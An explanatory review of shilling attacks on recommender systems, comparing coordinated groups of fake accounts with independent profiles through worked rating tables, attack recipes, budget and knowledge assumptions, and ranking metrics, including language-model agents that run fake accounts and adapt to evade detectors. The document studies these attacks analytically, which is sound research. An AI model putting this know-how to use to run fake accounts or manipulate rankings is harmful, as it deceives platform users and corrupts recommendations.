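# Group shilling attacks on recommender systems compared with single-profile attacks: coordination, ranking gains and detection

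## What a shilling attack is, and what counts as a group

A recommender system is software that chooses which few products, films or posts to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most learn from what people have rated, clicked or bought, and anyone who can open an account can add to that record. In a shilling attack, someone opens fake accounts and fills them with invented preferences so that the system shows one chosen item, the target item, to more people. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) reported some of the first experiments under that name. Other researchers call it data poisoning or profile injection, as *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) notes.

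An attacker with fifty accounts can fill in each one separately or plan all fifty together. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, report that accounts planned together raise an item higher in the rankings and escape detectors more often. To judge that result, readers need to know how a fake account changes recommendations and which sets of accounts count as a group.

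### How one fake profile changes a prediction

Nearly all of this research studies attacks on collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar histories liked. It needs no information about the items themselves. Suppose an online bookshop wants to predict how a customer, Nora, would rate a book she has not read, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reader | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Target book | Similarity to Nora |
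|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −1.00 |
| Fake account | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation over books A to D, which measures how closely two readers' ratings rise and fall together:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

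Everyone in the table averages 3 on those four books, so Nora's deviations from her average are 2, −1, 1 and −2, and Ben's are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The numerator is 6 and the denominator is √10 × √4, which gives 0.95.

The simplest prediction rule copies the rating of the most similar reader. Without the fake account, that reader is Ben, and the prediction for Nora is 2. Adding the fake account raises it to 5, because that account replaces Ben as the most similar reader. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, illustrates the attack with a similar table, in which the prediction also rises from 2 to 5.

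Real systems consult more than one neighbour. The standard formula, as Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, give it, starts from the user's own average and adds the neighbours' deviations from theirs, weighted by similarity:

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v}\text{sim}(u,v)\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|\text{sim}(u,v)|}$$

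The number of fake accounts matters even without coordination. With two neighbours, and averages again taken over books A to D, Nora's predicted rating before the attack is 2.4. One fake account displaces Dan as a neighbour and raises the prediction to 3.5. A second, identical account displaces Ben and raises it to 5. Mobasher and colleagues use twenty neighbours in their experiments, so a single fake account supplies at most one of twenty votes.

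The fake account in the table is also unrealistically good, since it copies Nora's ratings exactly. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues use the term "perfect knowledge attack" for an attack whose profiles match real ones in everything but the target. They doubt that anyone could craft one so accurately in practice.

### Two families of victim model

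The algorithm under attack is the victim model. The one just described is user-based filtering, which compares the rows of the table, one per user. Item-based filtering compares the columns. It finds books whose ratings across all readers resemble the target's, then predicts Nora's rating from her own ratings of those books. This is harder to manipulate because an attacker writes a whole row at a time but, as Burke and colleagues point out, can only add entries to a column that real readers have mostly filled. In Lam and Riedl's test on film ratings from 7,463 users, 25 fake accounts raised the predicted rating of the target films by an average of 1.03 points under user-based filtering and 0.36 under item-based filtering.

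Both methods work directly on the raw table. The second family, which most recent attack papers use, first compresses the table into vectors. In matrix factorisation every user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_u$, every item $i$ gets another, $\mathbf{y}_i$, and the predicted score is their product, $s_{ui}=\mathbf{x}_u\cdot\mathbf{y}_i$. Training adjusts the numbers until items that people chose score higher than items they did not. A common training objective, and the one Nguyen and colleagues write down, takes a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that the user did not, and minimises

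$$-\log\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj}),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (A further term keeps the vectors small.)

When such a model trains on a fake account's interaction with the target item $i$, the training step moves $\mathbf{y}_i$ in the direction of the account's vector, by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})$. Other steps move the account's vector towards the other items in its profile. Real users who like those items tend to have vectors pointing the same way, so the target's score rises for them as well. The multiplier shrinks as the target comes to outrank other items for that account, so fifty accounts that all pull in one direction may have less and less effect. This is one mechanical reason to think that planning the accounts together could help, though only experiments can show how much.

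Graph models also treat the data as a network, with a link between each user and each item the user has chosen, and compute every vector partly by averaging repeatedly over linked neighbours. A fake account that has chosen both the target and a popular book creates a path from the target, through the fake account and the popular book, to every real reader of that book. Mu, Liu and colleagues write in *Trust-GRS* that this averaging makes graph recommenders more vulnerable to fake profiles, and so does contrastive learning, a training technique that many newer graph models use.

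### What goes into a fake profile

*Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a fake profile into four parts: the target item, selected items, filler items and unrated items. The attacker picks the selected items to make the account resemble as many useful real users as possible. Filler items pad out the profile so that it passes for an ordinary one. The unrated items are the rest of the catalogue, normally almost all of it.

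Four recipes for filling in these parts recur throughout the literature, mostly as the baselines that a new attack has to beat:

- **Random.** The attacker picks filler items at random and rates them around the average of all ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl drew theirs from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1.
- **Average.** The fillers are again random, but each gets a rating near that item's own average, which the attacker must first find out.
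- **Bandwagon.** To random fillers the attacker adds a few bestsellers with the maximum rating, since a great many real users will have rated them too. Public sales charts supply all the necessary knowledge.
- **Segment.** The selected items are favourites of one audience, and they get the maximum rating along with the target. The fillers get the minimum.

The extra knowledge used in an average attack makes it much more effective than a random attack against user-based filtering. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, twenty-five random profiles raised predictions by half a point, while average profiles raised them by a full point. A segment attack has to be measured on the users it targets, because averaging over all users hides its effect. Williams and colleagues aimed one at people who liked films such as *Alien*, *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The effect across all users was unremarkable, but only around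 ten fake accounts were needed to shift predictions for the horror fans by about 0.6 points, even under item-based filtering.

These recipes date from systems with star ratings. Many newer experiments record only whether a user interacted with an item, and a fake profile is then just a list of items. The random and average recipes differ only in the ratings they give to fillers, so they are identical on such data.

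Push attacks promote the target, and nuke attacks demote it. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2023) treats a nuke attack as a push attack with its goal reversed, and most papers test only push attacks. Reversing the goal does not always work, however. When Lam and Riedl used a hundred random profiles to nuke films under item-based filtering, the films appeared in users' top forty more than three times as often as before, and they were not sure why.

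### The budget

The attacker's budget has two parts, the number of fake accounts and the number of items each may rate. Papers usually state the number of accounts as a share of real users, which Nguyen and colleagues vary from 0.5% to 3%. Much of this research uses the small MovieLens dataset of 943 users, where 1% is about ten accounts. On a service with ten million users, 1% would be a hundred thousand, so applying the same percentage there requires considering whether anyone could open that many accounts unnoticed.

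Attacks with more accounts generally reach more people. Sundar and colleagues took a film with 31 ratings, averaging 1.9, that appeared in nobody's top forty, and pushed it with random profiles amounting to between 1% and 7% of users. The number of people who saw it grew with the size of the attack. Beyond a point, though, adding fillers to each profile made the fake accounts less like real ones and weakened the attack. The best profile length depends on the system under attack. Lam and Riedl made every fake account rate all 3,404 films because the algorithm they attacked discounted similarities based on few shared ratings.

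Attacks with similar numbers of accounts can insert very different numbers of ratings. Lam and Riedl's smallest attack used twenty-five accounts and put about 85,000 ratings into the system. A 3% attack in Sundar and colleagues' set-up, with fillers at 2% of the catalogue, has twenty-eight accounts and fewer than a thousand ratings. A fair test of coordination therefore has to hold both the number of accounts and the number of ratings fixed.

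### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the victim system's algorithm and internal parameters, and can calculate exactly how a given fake rating would change the result. A black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor its parameters. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) defines the categories by knowledge of the model, and its grey-box example is an attacker who scrapes some data from the web and trains a local imitation of the victim system to practise on.

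Papers differ on whether a "black-box" attacker can have access to training data. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses the term only for an attacker who feeds inputs to the system and sees the resulting recommendations, perhaps with some auxiliary data. It classes access to part of the training data as grey-box knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes its setting as black-box but gives the attacker some or all of the victim's training data. Huang's attacker likewise knows nothing about the model but can read the users' ratings. The usual justification for this access is that many sites publish their users' ratings, so anyone can collect them. This is true of star ratings on a public review page, but much less plausible for clicks and viewing histories, which platforms keep private.

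A black-box attacker may also have the advantage of feedback during the attack. The attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' study cannot see inside the victim system, but sees the recommendation lists returned to the fake accounts and adjusts the attack in response. The procedure also takes the clean table of user interactions as an input. This attacker therefore has more information than one following a fixed recipe, though both count as black-box. If the group attack outperforms the fixed recipe, the feedback may explain part of the difference.

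### A lone account, independent profiles and a coordinated group

Papers that compare "group" attacks with "individual" or "single-profile" ones almost always test many fake accounts in both cases. They use "individual attack" to mean a large set of profiles that the attacker built separately. Attacks with exactly one fake account are rare. Huang presented the first study of them in 2023 and observed that all earlier methods inject several profiles, typically about fifty.

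It helps to keep three cases apart. A lone account is an attack with a single fake profile. Independent profiles are many fake profiles, each built without regard to the others. In a coordinated group, the attacker decides the contents, roles or timing of the accounts jointly. For contents, the dividing line has a simple mathematical form. Write $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the fake profiles, $t$ for the target and $D$ for whatever data the attacker holds. The profiles are independent if

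$$P(r_1,\dots,r_m\mid t,D)=\prod_{w=1}^{m}P(r_w\mid t,D),$$

which is to say that, once the target and the data are fixed, knowledge of one profile tells you nothing more about the next. A practical version of the test is to imagine deleting one account from the plan and to ask whether the attacker would then have written any of the others differently.

By this test, profiles do not form a group just because they share a target or an owner. Fifty bandwagon profiles may all contain the same five bestsellers and still be independent, because each would contain them even if the other forty-nine did not exist. Accounts that help one another are not necessarily a group either. *Is Trust Robust?* examines a recommender that gives more weight to users whose ratings have predicted other users' ratings well. In such a system, ten fake profiles with similar ratings raise one another's weight and end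 up with more influence than genuine users, even if nobody assigned them roles. The cases furthest from a group attack are what *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (2023) calls unorganised attacks, in which separate attackers use a few profiles each, on different items, with no organiser.

Nguyen and colleagues say that most existing attacks are collections of independent fake users. This is plainly true of the four recipes, and it also fits an earlier attack they describe, in which a separate language-model agent writes each fake account from the same instructions. Their own system has a central coordinator that gives accounts different roles, changes those roles as the attack proceeds and keeps some accounts idle. Other work falls between independent accounts and central coordination. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive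 Latent Diffusion* (2025) criticizes an earlier profile generator for not explicitly keeping its fake users different from one another. A generator that does enforce this variety makes each profile's contents depend on the others, even if no account has a role or a schedule. Two papers that both test a "group" may therefore be testing quite different degrees of coordination.

The word "group" has been used loosely from the start. Lam and Riedl wrote in 2004 of arranging for "a group of users" to vouch for an item, but generated every fake account separately. A year later, Su, Zeng and Chen named the organised version "group shilling" in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*. Some authors have since used "group" for the victims as well. Turkoglu Kaya, Tindall and Meng (2025), in *Multi-criteria group shilling attacks*, study a different problem, coordinated fake accounts in systems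 that recommend to groups of people, such as a family choosing a film together.

For ordinary recommenders, the three cases separate two effects that are easy to run together. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of real test users whose ten recommendations include the target. The advantage of a coordinated group of $m$ accounts over a lone account splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{group}}(m)-H(1)=\big[H_{\text{group}}(m)-H_{\text{indep}}(m)\big]+\big[H_{\text{indep}}(m)-H(1)\big]$$

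The second bracket is the attacker's gain from the number of accounts alone. Only the first is due to coordination. The usual experiment estimates it by comparing a planned group with the same number of accounts generated by a random, bandwagon or similar method. This comparison isolates the effect of coordination only if the two sides differ in nothing else. A group would probably beat fifty random profiles even without coordination if its profiles came from a better generator, or if its attacker received feedback that the baseline attacker did not.

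## How fake profiles are built, independently and as a group

Published attacks vary widely in which decisions the attacker makes separately for each profile and which apply to the whole set. An attack's name is a poor guide to this, because the attacker chooses all the profiles jointly in some attacks that aren't called group attacks, while some group attacks differ very little from a set of independent profiles.

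### One account

An attacker with one account has no other profiles to coordinate and only has to decide what to put in that one. Huang's 2023 study of this case represents the victim's data as a network of users and items. The attack adds one user and generates that user's features and links to items.

In a graph model, a single fake profile with 20 filler items creates paths from the target item through those 20 items. An attacker with ten such profiles can create one path through each of 200 different fillers, or ten paths through each of the same 20. Only attackers with several profiles have this choice, and group attacks differ largely in how they make it.

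The lone attack also suggests a simple baseline for a group attack, which is to copy the best single profile fifty times. The copies still count as independent profiles, but they concentrate the whole attack on one set of ratings. A platform would easily find fifty identical accounts, but comparing their ranking gain with a group's would show how much of the group's advantage comes from variety among its members. Nguyen and colleagues compare their group attack with ten others, but not with this baseline.

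### Profiles learned from real users

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes AUSH, short for Augmented Shilling Attack, which starts from a real user's profile, called a template. Suppose the template is the profile of Chloe from the bookshop example, who likes books B and D and dislikes A and C. The attacker copies a sample of her ratings into a new account as fillers. A neural network, the generator, then adds ratings for the selected items, which the attacker picked to reach a certain audience or to hurt a competitor. The target gets the top rating.

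Lin and colleagues train the generator in a generative adversarial network, where a discriminator learns to tell real profiles from fake ones and the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator misclassifies. A reconstruction loss also penalizes the generator for departing from what the template user actually did with the selected items, including leaving some unrated. A shilling loss penalizes ratings that do not serve the attacker's secondary aims, such as demoting rivals. These two losses can conflict, because if the template user rated a rival item highly, a profile that resembles theirs will help that rival.

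All AUSH profiles contain the same selected items, but each takes its filler items from its own template, a real user's profile. None of the three penalties compares one fake profile with another, so deleting one would leave the rest unchanged. The profiles are therefore independent, even though one network produced them all. They differ only because their templates differ, and two similar templates will give two similar fakes. Lin and colleagues count this inherited variety as an advantage over random and average attacks, whose profiles show no particular tastes. An AUSH profile can show a taste for niche items if its template does.

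Leg-UP, the system in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, keeps the templates, generator and discriminator and adds a surrogate, a recommender that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim. The generator learns from how well its profiles promote the target on the surrogate and how well they fool the discriminator.

This addition gives Leg-UP a little coordination. The surrogate's response depends on all the fake profiles in its training data, so the generator learns from their combined effect. After training, the same generator produces every profile, but it works from one template at a time and has no information about the profiles it has already produced.

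### A language model behind each account

AUSH and Leg-UP both need the ratings of real users. In *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted an attack that works without those ratings. Their system, AgentSA, uses a language model to simulate each fake user. The same team presented an earlier version, Agent4SR, in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025).

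The attacker gives the model the target's title and category. The model lists the target's features and generates a persona who would want it, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. For a large high-definition screen, examples include a 28-year-old software engineer and a 70-year-old retired woman who watches television. A second query checks whether the persona would like the target. If not, the model generates another.

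Each persona that passes gets an account, which rates and reviews the target. The recommender then shows the account batches of other items, called filler items. The model picks the ones that suit the persona, then rates and reviews them. It is given a few of the account's earlier ratings and reviews to keep the account's tastes consistent. To exploit recommenders that also learn from review text, the model mentions features in its filler reviews that those items share with the target.

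Gu and colleagues ran the attack with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on three Amazon datasets. They added fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users, or about 172 accounts for the 3,441 users in the books dataset. They had no live shop to supply the batches, so they drew items at random in proportion to popularity. The fake accounts therefore did not react to anything the victim system recommended.

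Up to this point, each account is built independently. Before the accounts start rating, however, the attacker generates more personas than the attack needs and uses the language model to choose a varied subset. Whether the retired television viewer gets an account then depends on which other personas are in the pool, so the profiles are no longer independent. This coordination is slight, since it happens once and affects only the choice of personas. It also relies on the language model's assessment of variety, not a numerical measure of difference.

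In an ablation study, Gu and colleagues removed the diversity step and kept the rest of the attack the same, which gave a rare test of coordination on its own. Removing the step hardly changed how often the target reached users' top ten. However, the step adds very little coordination, and the result applies only to a persona-based attack on two recommenders that use reviews.

### Dividing the targets

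In 2005, Su and colleagues described two kinds of organised attack for promoting several items. In one, every member of the group rates all the targets and hides those ratings among ordinary ones. In the other, the organiser divides the targets among the members, so that each receives only a subset. They had observed companies and "click-clubs" that sold this service to sellers who needed better ratings.

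They simulated both kinds on film ratings, with ten targets per group. When the targets were split, each member rated five of the ten. If the organiser assigns the targets at random, two members share 2.5 targets on average instead of all ten. The simulated accounts hardly varied in other respects. Each also rated the first 100 films in the dataset, with random scores.

When a group of forty profiles splits its targets among its members, each target receives twenty fake ratings instead of forty, and the organiser would need eighty accounts to make up the difference. The experiment does not show whether splitting is worthwhile, because Su and colleagues measured the average error of all predictions, not the targets' positions in the ranking. Most of the recent experiments cannot show this either. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, promote only one item per attack, so the profiles have no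 targets to split.

### Keeping members apart

With a single target, an organiser can still ration the fillers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Tricksy Group Shilling Attack Model against Recommender Systems*, proposed a model that makes every pair of group members very different from each other. The model has a strict and a loose version, and Turkoglu Kaya and colleagues set out the rules for both:

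- **Strict.** The members have no rated item in common except the target.
- **Loose.** Any two members may have at most two fillers in common, and no filler may appear in more than two profiles.

Everything else follows a standard attack method, either random or average, which makes the model unusually useful for evaluating coordination. A loose group based on the random attack and a plain random attack can have the same number of accounts, profile lengths and rating rule, and differ only in which accounts rate which filler items. Any difference in outcome is then due to coordination.

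Rationing also limits the size of a group. If the catalogue has $N$ possible fillers and each profile uses $F$ of them, the number of members $m$ must satisfy

$$m_{\text{strict}}\le \frac{N}{F},\qquad m_{\text{loose}}\le \frac{2N}{F}.$$

Turkoglu Kaya and colleagues chose the loose version because the strict one makes groups too small. Their larger dataset has 1,471 films, and they added 183 fake accounts to it. With five targets and 15 fillers per account, a strict group could have at most 97 members and a loose one 195. They also tested profiles with 74 fillers, which lowers the loose limit to 39. The 183 accounts would then have to form at least five groups for each to follow the rules.

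When profiles are short, such a group differs little from a set of independent accounts. Two independent accounts that each pick 15 fillers at random from this catalogue share 0.15 fillers on average, so nearly every pair satisfies the loose rule by chance. The limit on how many profiles can use each filler makes more of a difference. With 183 independent accounts, around 29% of the films would appear in three or more fake profiles, which the loose rule forbids. The group therefore spreads its fillers more evenly, but few pairs of its accounts look more distinct than independent pairs would. With 74 fillers each, two independent accounts share 3.7 on average, and the typical pair breaks the rule.

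Requiring group members to use different filler items is a real constraint only when profiles are long, the catalogue is small or the attack recipe favours the same items. It would completely change a bandwagon attack, because only one member of a strict group could rate any given bestseller. The others would have to use items that fewer real users have rated, so the attacker would gain variety among the profiles but could not reuse the most widely rated fillers.

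*AGSA* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2017) extends the loose version of the group attack by planning the time intervals between the group's ratings. Timing may affect a recommender that favours recent activity, or a detector that looks for bursts of ratings. It has no effect on a recommender that ignores dates and trains on a finished table of ratings, because the table is the same whatever order the ratings arrived in.

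### Members who vouch for one another

In the trust-based recommender that O'Donovan and Smyth tested in *Is Trust Robust?*, every user $p$ has a trust score for each item $i$:

$$\text{trust}(p,i)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions of } i \text{ from } p}{\text{number of predictions of } i \text{ from } p}$$

To compute trust in a neighbour $p$ for an item, the system predicts other users' ratings of the item from $p$'s profile alone and counts a prediction as correct if it is close enough to the real rating. Each neighbour's weight in a recommendation is the harmonic mean of trust and similarity, so a neighbour has much influence only if both are high.

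Fake accounts can raise each other's trust scores because they are among the users whose ratings the system tries to predict. They all give the target item the top score, so each one predicts the others' ratings of it perfectly. If a fake account correctly predicts half of an item's ten genuine ratings, its trust score is 0.5. When 99 similar fake accounts join it, 104 of its 109 predictions are correct and the score rises to 0.95. With 400 genuine ratings, the same 99 accounts would raise it only from 0.5 to 0.6. By this arithmetic, adding fake accounts helps most with tail items, which few people have rated.

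O'Donovan and Smyth tested attacks on *Toy Story*, a popular film that 452 of the 943 users in their data had rated. They used average-attack profiles and varied the attack size up to 15%. At 15%, the predicted rating rose by about 1.5 points with trust scores and by 0.8 with ordinary user-based filtering. When they calculated trust from predictions for genuine users only, the rise fell to 0.2, so trust scores protected the system once fake accounts could no longer raise one another's trust. A real platform could not do this directly, because it would have to know which users are genuine. Calculating trust from 100 randomly chosen users also reduced the rise, to about 0.6. This is hard to explain if the sample contained the same proportion of fake accounts as the full set of users.

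Nobody coordinated these profiles, so the effect belongs to the gain from the number of accounts and not to planning.

An attacker could design fake profiles to support one another, but this conflicts with keeping the profiles dissimilar. A recommender that predicts one user's ratings from another's must first measure how similar the two users are, which requires several items rated by both. Profiles in a strict group share only the target item, so they cannot support one another. Whether a group's profiles should be similar or varied therefore depends on the recommender under attack.

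### Choosing every profile at once

Each form of planning described so far coordinates one feature of the profiles and leaves the rest to a recipe. An attacker can also treat the whole set as a single unknown and search for the best one. Write $\tilde R$ for the table of fake profiles, with one row per account, and $\theta(\tilde R)$ for the recommender that results from training on the real and fake data together. The problem is then

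$$\max_{\tilde R}\; H\big(\theta(\tilde R)\big),$$

where $H$ is the target's hit rate and $\tilde R$ must stay within the budget.

A simple example shows what choosing fake profiles jointly can add. Suppose a site has 60 horror fans and 40 comedy fans, and each audience starts to see the target item once two fake accounts have appealed to it. The attacker has four accounts.

| How the attacker assigns the four accounts | People who see the target |
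|---|---|
| All four to the larger audience | 60 |
| Each by the toss of a coin | 69 on average |
| Two to each audience | 100 |

Random variety captures less than a quarter of the benefit of planning. With only two accounts, however, both should target the horror fans, because splitting them would reach nobody. Solving the joint problem would give the right allocation in both this case and the previous one, but maximising variety would fail in this one. Real recommenders rarely have such sharp thresholds, but the hit rate does, because a user counts once when the target enters the top ten and further gains with that user add nothing.

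*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) addresses the joint problem for matrix factorisation. Its attack, which Nguyen and colleagues call PGA, assumes a white-box attacker who starts with a set of fake profiles and calculates how a small change in each of their ratings would alter the trained model. The attacker then changes every rating in the direction that helps the attack, trims the result to fit the budget, and repeats the process.

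Because all the accounts shape the same model, the best change to one depends on what the others contain. If some accounts already get the target item recommended to horror fans, aiming another account at those fans adds little, so the search shifts it towards a different audience. The accounts have no roles and no program directs them, but removing one would change how the others are built, so they count as a coordinated group by the previous section's test. Accounts that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical, so the attacker has to begin with varied profiles to get any division of labour.

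PoisonRec, from 2020, works without access to the model. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error according to a numerical reward. The attacking program injects fake activity, observes how often the system then recommends the target, and adjusts its policy for choosing items. The reward measures the combined effect of all the fake activity, so the policy adapts to what works for the set. This reward is less precise than PGA's calculation, which gives a separate value for every fake rating, because it does not show which accounts contributed to the result.

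*Multi-Agent Attacks for Black-Box Social Recommendations* (2024) presents MultiAttack, in which several learning agents coordinate the items in the fake profiles and the fake users' social links. This is less like a team of fake users than the name suggests. The attack targets recommenders that use friendships as well as ratings, and it aims to make recommendations worse in general rather than to promote a chosen item. The paper is good evidence that researchers had studied coordinated fake accounts before 2026, but it does not estimate how coordination affects a target item's ranking.

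### AGAS and changes of plan during an attack

All of these methods finish planning before the real attack begins. The system that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2026, the Agentic Group Attack System or AGAS, plans as it goes. A language model acts as Coordinator, and further language-model agents, the workers, each run one fake account. The attack proceeds in rounds. In each round the Coordinator chooses a strategy for the group and gives every worker one of four roles:

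| Role | What the account does in that round |
|---|---|
| Profiler | Rates ordinary items and gathers information about how the recommender responds |
| Sniper | Promotes the target |
| Camouflageur | Rates ordinary items only |
| Inactive | Nothing |

Control is only partly central, because the workers choose the individual items themselves, and each has a memory of its past actions. The Coordinator also checks how much the accounts overlap. Wang, Wu and colleagues limited such overlap with a fixed rule.

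The attacker measures progress mainly by the target's position in the fake accounts' own recommendation lists. A recommender normally leaves out items that a user has already chosen, so an account that has promoted the target will no longer find it in its own list. The group therefore needs some accounts to promote the target and others, which have not interacted with it, to track its position. A lone account can track the position only until it promotes the target.

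AGAS also uses the feedback to guess what kind of recommender it is attacking. If promoting the target directly improves its position, the Coordinator treats the recommender as a matrix-factorisation model and continues. If not, it assumes a graph model and looks for bridge items, which connect the target to real users who might like it. It finds them by ranking items by how often people connected to the target have rated them, which requires the real users' data as well as the lists. If other signals suggest that the platform is ignoring the accounts' ratings, the Coordinator can reduce activity or rest some accounts.

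Nguyen and colleagues allow up to 18 rounds. A 3% attack on the small MovieLens dataset uses 28 accounts, so it requires at most 18 decisions by the Coordinator and about 500 short calls to workers. They report that bringing a target into the top ten takes about 24 minutes, with no prior training. The hit rate was still rising at 18 rounds, but they stopped there because later rounds require more resources. Rounds are therefore part of the attack budget, along with accounts and ratings, though attacks that inject everything at once do not use this part.

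The 24-minute figure comes from an offline experiment. On a working platform, the attacker would have to wait for the recommender to process each round of ratings before seeing any effect on the recommendation lists. If the platform retrained its model every night, 18 rounds would take 18 days. The attacker would also find it harder than in a simulation to detect that the platform was discarding ratings, since platforms have no reason to tell an account that its ratings no longer count.

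After the last round, Nguyen and colleagues combine all the fake ratings with the real data and train the victim recommender from scratch. As with AGSA, the timing of the ratings therefore has no direct effect on the final ranking. A round of inactivity can affect it only by changing which ratings the accounts eventually make. Ranking results for AGAS thus measure the quality of the final set of profiles, regardless of how the Coordinator arrived at it.

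### Whether earlier attacks were independent

The methods above can be set against the claim that most attacks before AGAS were collections of independent fake users.

| Attack | What the attacker decides jointly | Feedback about the target |
|---|---|---|
| AUSH | Only the list of selected items | None |
| Leg-UP | A shared generator | From a surrogate, in training |
| AgentSA | Which personas get accounts | None |
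| Divided targets (Su and colleagues) | Who rates which target | None |
| Strict and loose groups (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | Who rates which filler | None |
| AGSA | Fillers and timing | None |
| PGA | Every fake rating | Calculated from the model |
| PoisonRec | A policy for all the fake activity | Reward from trial attacks |
| AGAS | Strategy and roles, in every round | Lists shown to its own accounts |

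Nguyen and colleagues' claim holds for the standard recipes and AUSH, and nearly holds for AgentSA, but it fails for much of the literature they review. At least five of the ten attacks they compare set the contents of the fake accounts jointly. These include PGA and PoisonRec, as well as GSPAttack and CLeaR, which alternate between training a recommender on the current fake data and revising that data in response. In the fifth, AgentAttack, a language model assembles a set from ready-made profiles, testing combinations on a surrogate and discarding weak ones.

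The AGAS paper omits the older work on group shilling, citing neither Su and colleagues nor Wang, Wu and colleagues, although two of the five detectors it tests were built to find group attacks. AGAS differs from earlier attacks in having a central planner that assigns roles and decides when each account acts. But attacks had been coordinated for well over a decade before it, in the broader sense that the attacker chose each account's contents with the others in mind.

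PoisonRec and PGA also coordinate their fake profiles, so AGAS's margin over them cannot measure the value of coordination itself. The random and bandwagon attacks build profiles independently, but they also lack the language model that picks items in AGAS, so comparing AGAS with them does not isolate the effect of coordination either.

Gu and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier reinforcement-learning attacks already relied on periodic feedback from the recommender, and objected that attackers can rarely get it. This objection is weaker against AGAS, which uses only what any account holder can see. The more important difference is that a reinforcement-learning attack trains its policy on trial runs before the attacker deploys it. AGAS learns during the attack, without trial runs, so the ratings from its early rounds stay in the data and the Coordinator has to build on them.

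AGAS adds adaptation during a single attack. Adaptation and coordination are separable. For example, fifty accounts could each watch their own recommendations and adjust their own ratings without any information about the other forty-nine. Comparing AGAS with fifty such accounts, using the same language model and budget, would show what the Coordinator contributes.

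## How often the target is recommended before the attack

Most recent papers measure an attack's success by the hit rate, which is how often the target is recommended. Comparing a planned group with independent profiles also requires a starting point, the no-attack rate, which is the target's hit rate before anyone adds a fake profile. Many experiments promote obscure items whose no-attack rate is close to zero, so an attack that reaches only a few people can produce a very large percentage increase.

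### Measures of success

For a target item $t$ and a set $U$ of real test users, the hit rate is

$$\text{HR@}K(t)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[t\in \text{Top}_K(u)\big],$$

where $\text{Top}_K(u)$ is the list of $K$ items recommended to user $u$, and the bracket counts 1 if the target is on the list and 0 if not. $K$ is usually 10.

NDCG@$K$, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, differs from the hit rate in giving more credit for higher places. With a single target it reduces to

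$$\text{NDCG@}K(t)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{\mathbf{1}[t\in \text{Top}_K(u)]}{\log_2(\text{rank}_u(t)+1)},$$

so first place is worth 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

Prediction shift comes from the older research on star ratings. It is the average change in the target's predicted rating, from $p$ before the attack to $p'$ after it:

$$\text{PS}(t)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\big(p'_{u,t}-p_{u,t}\big).$$

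These measures can give completely different results. In the example below, a bookshop recommends ten books to each of four readers, and two attacks promote the same book. Each cell gives the book's predicted rating and, in brackets, its rank for that reader.

| Reader | Before | After attack A | After attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2.4 (900th) | 3.9 (150th) | 2.4 (900th) |
| Ben | 2.0 (1,100th) | 3.5 (300th) | 2.0 (1,100th) |
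| Chloe | 4.4 (14th) | 4.5 (11th) | 4.7 (3rd) |
| Dan | 4.3 (20th) | 4.4 (15th) | 4.6 (7th) |
| Prediction shift | | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| HR@10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| NDCG@10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Attack A has more than five times the prediction shift of attack B, but nobody sees the book.

Lam and Riedl devised another measure for attacks that promote several items at once, expected top-$N$ occupancy, which is the average number of target items in a user's top $N$, with ties broken at random. In their example, one target is second on a list of five, and another ties with two ordinary items for the last two places. The second target gets a place two times out of three, so the occupancy for that user is 1.67. With one target and no ties, occupancy equals the hit rate. With 22 targets, it is the sum of their hit rates and can be well above 1.

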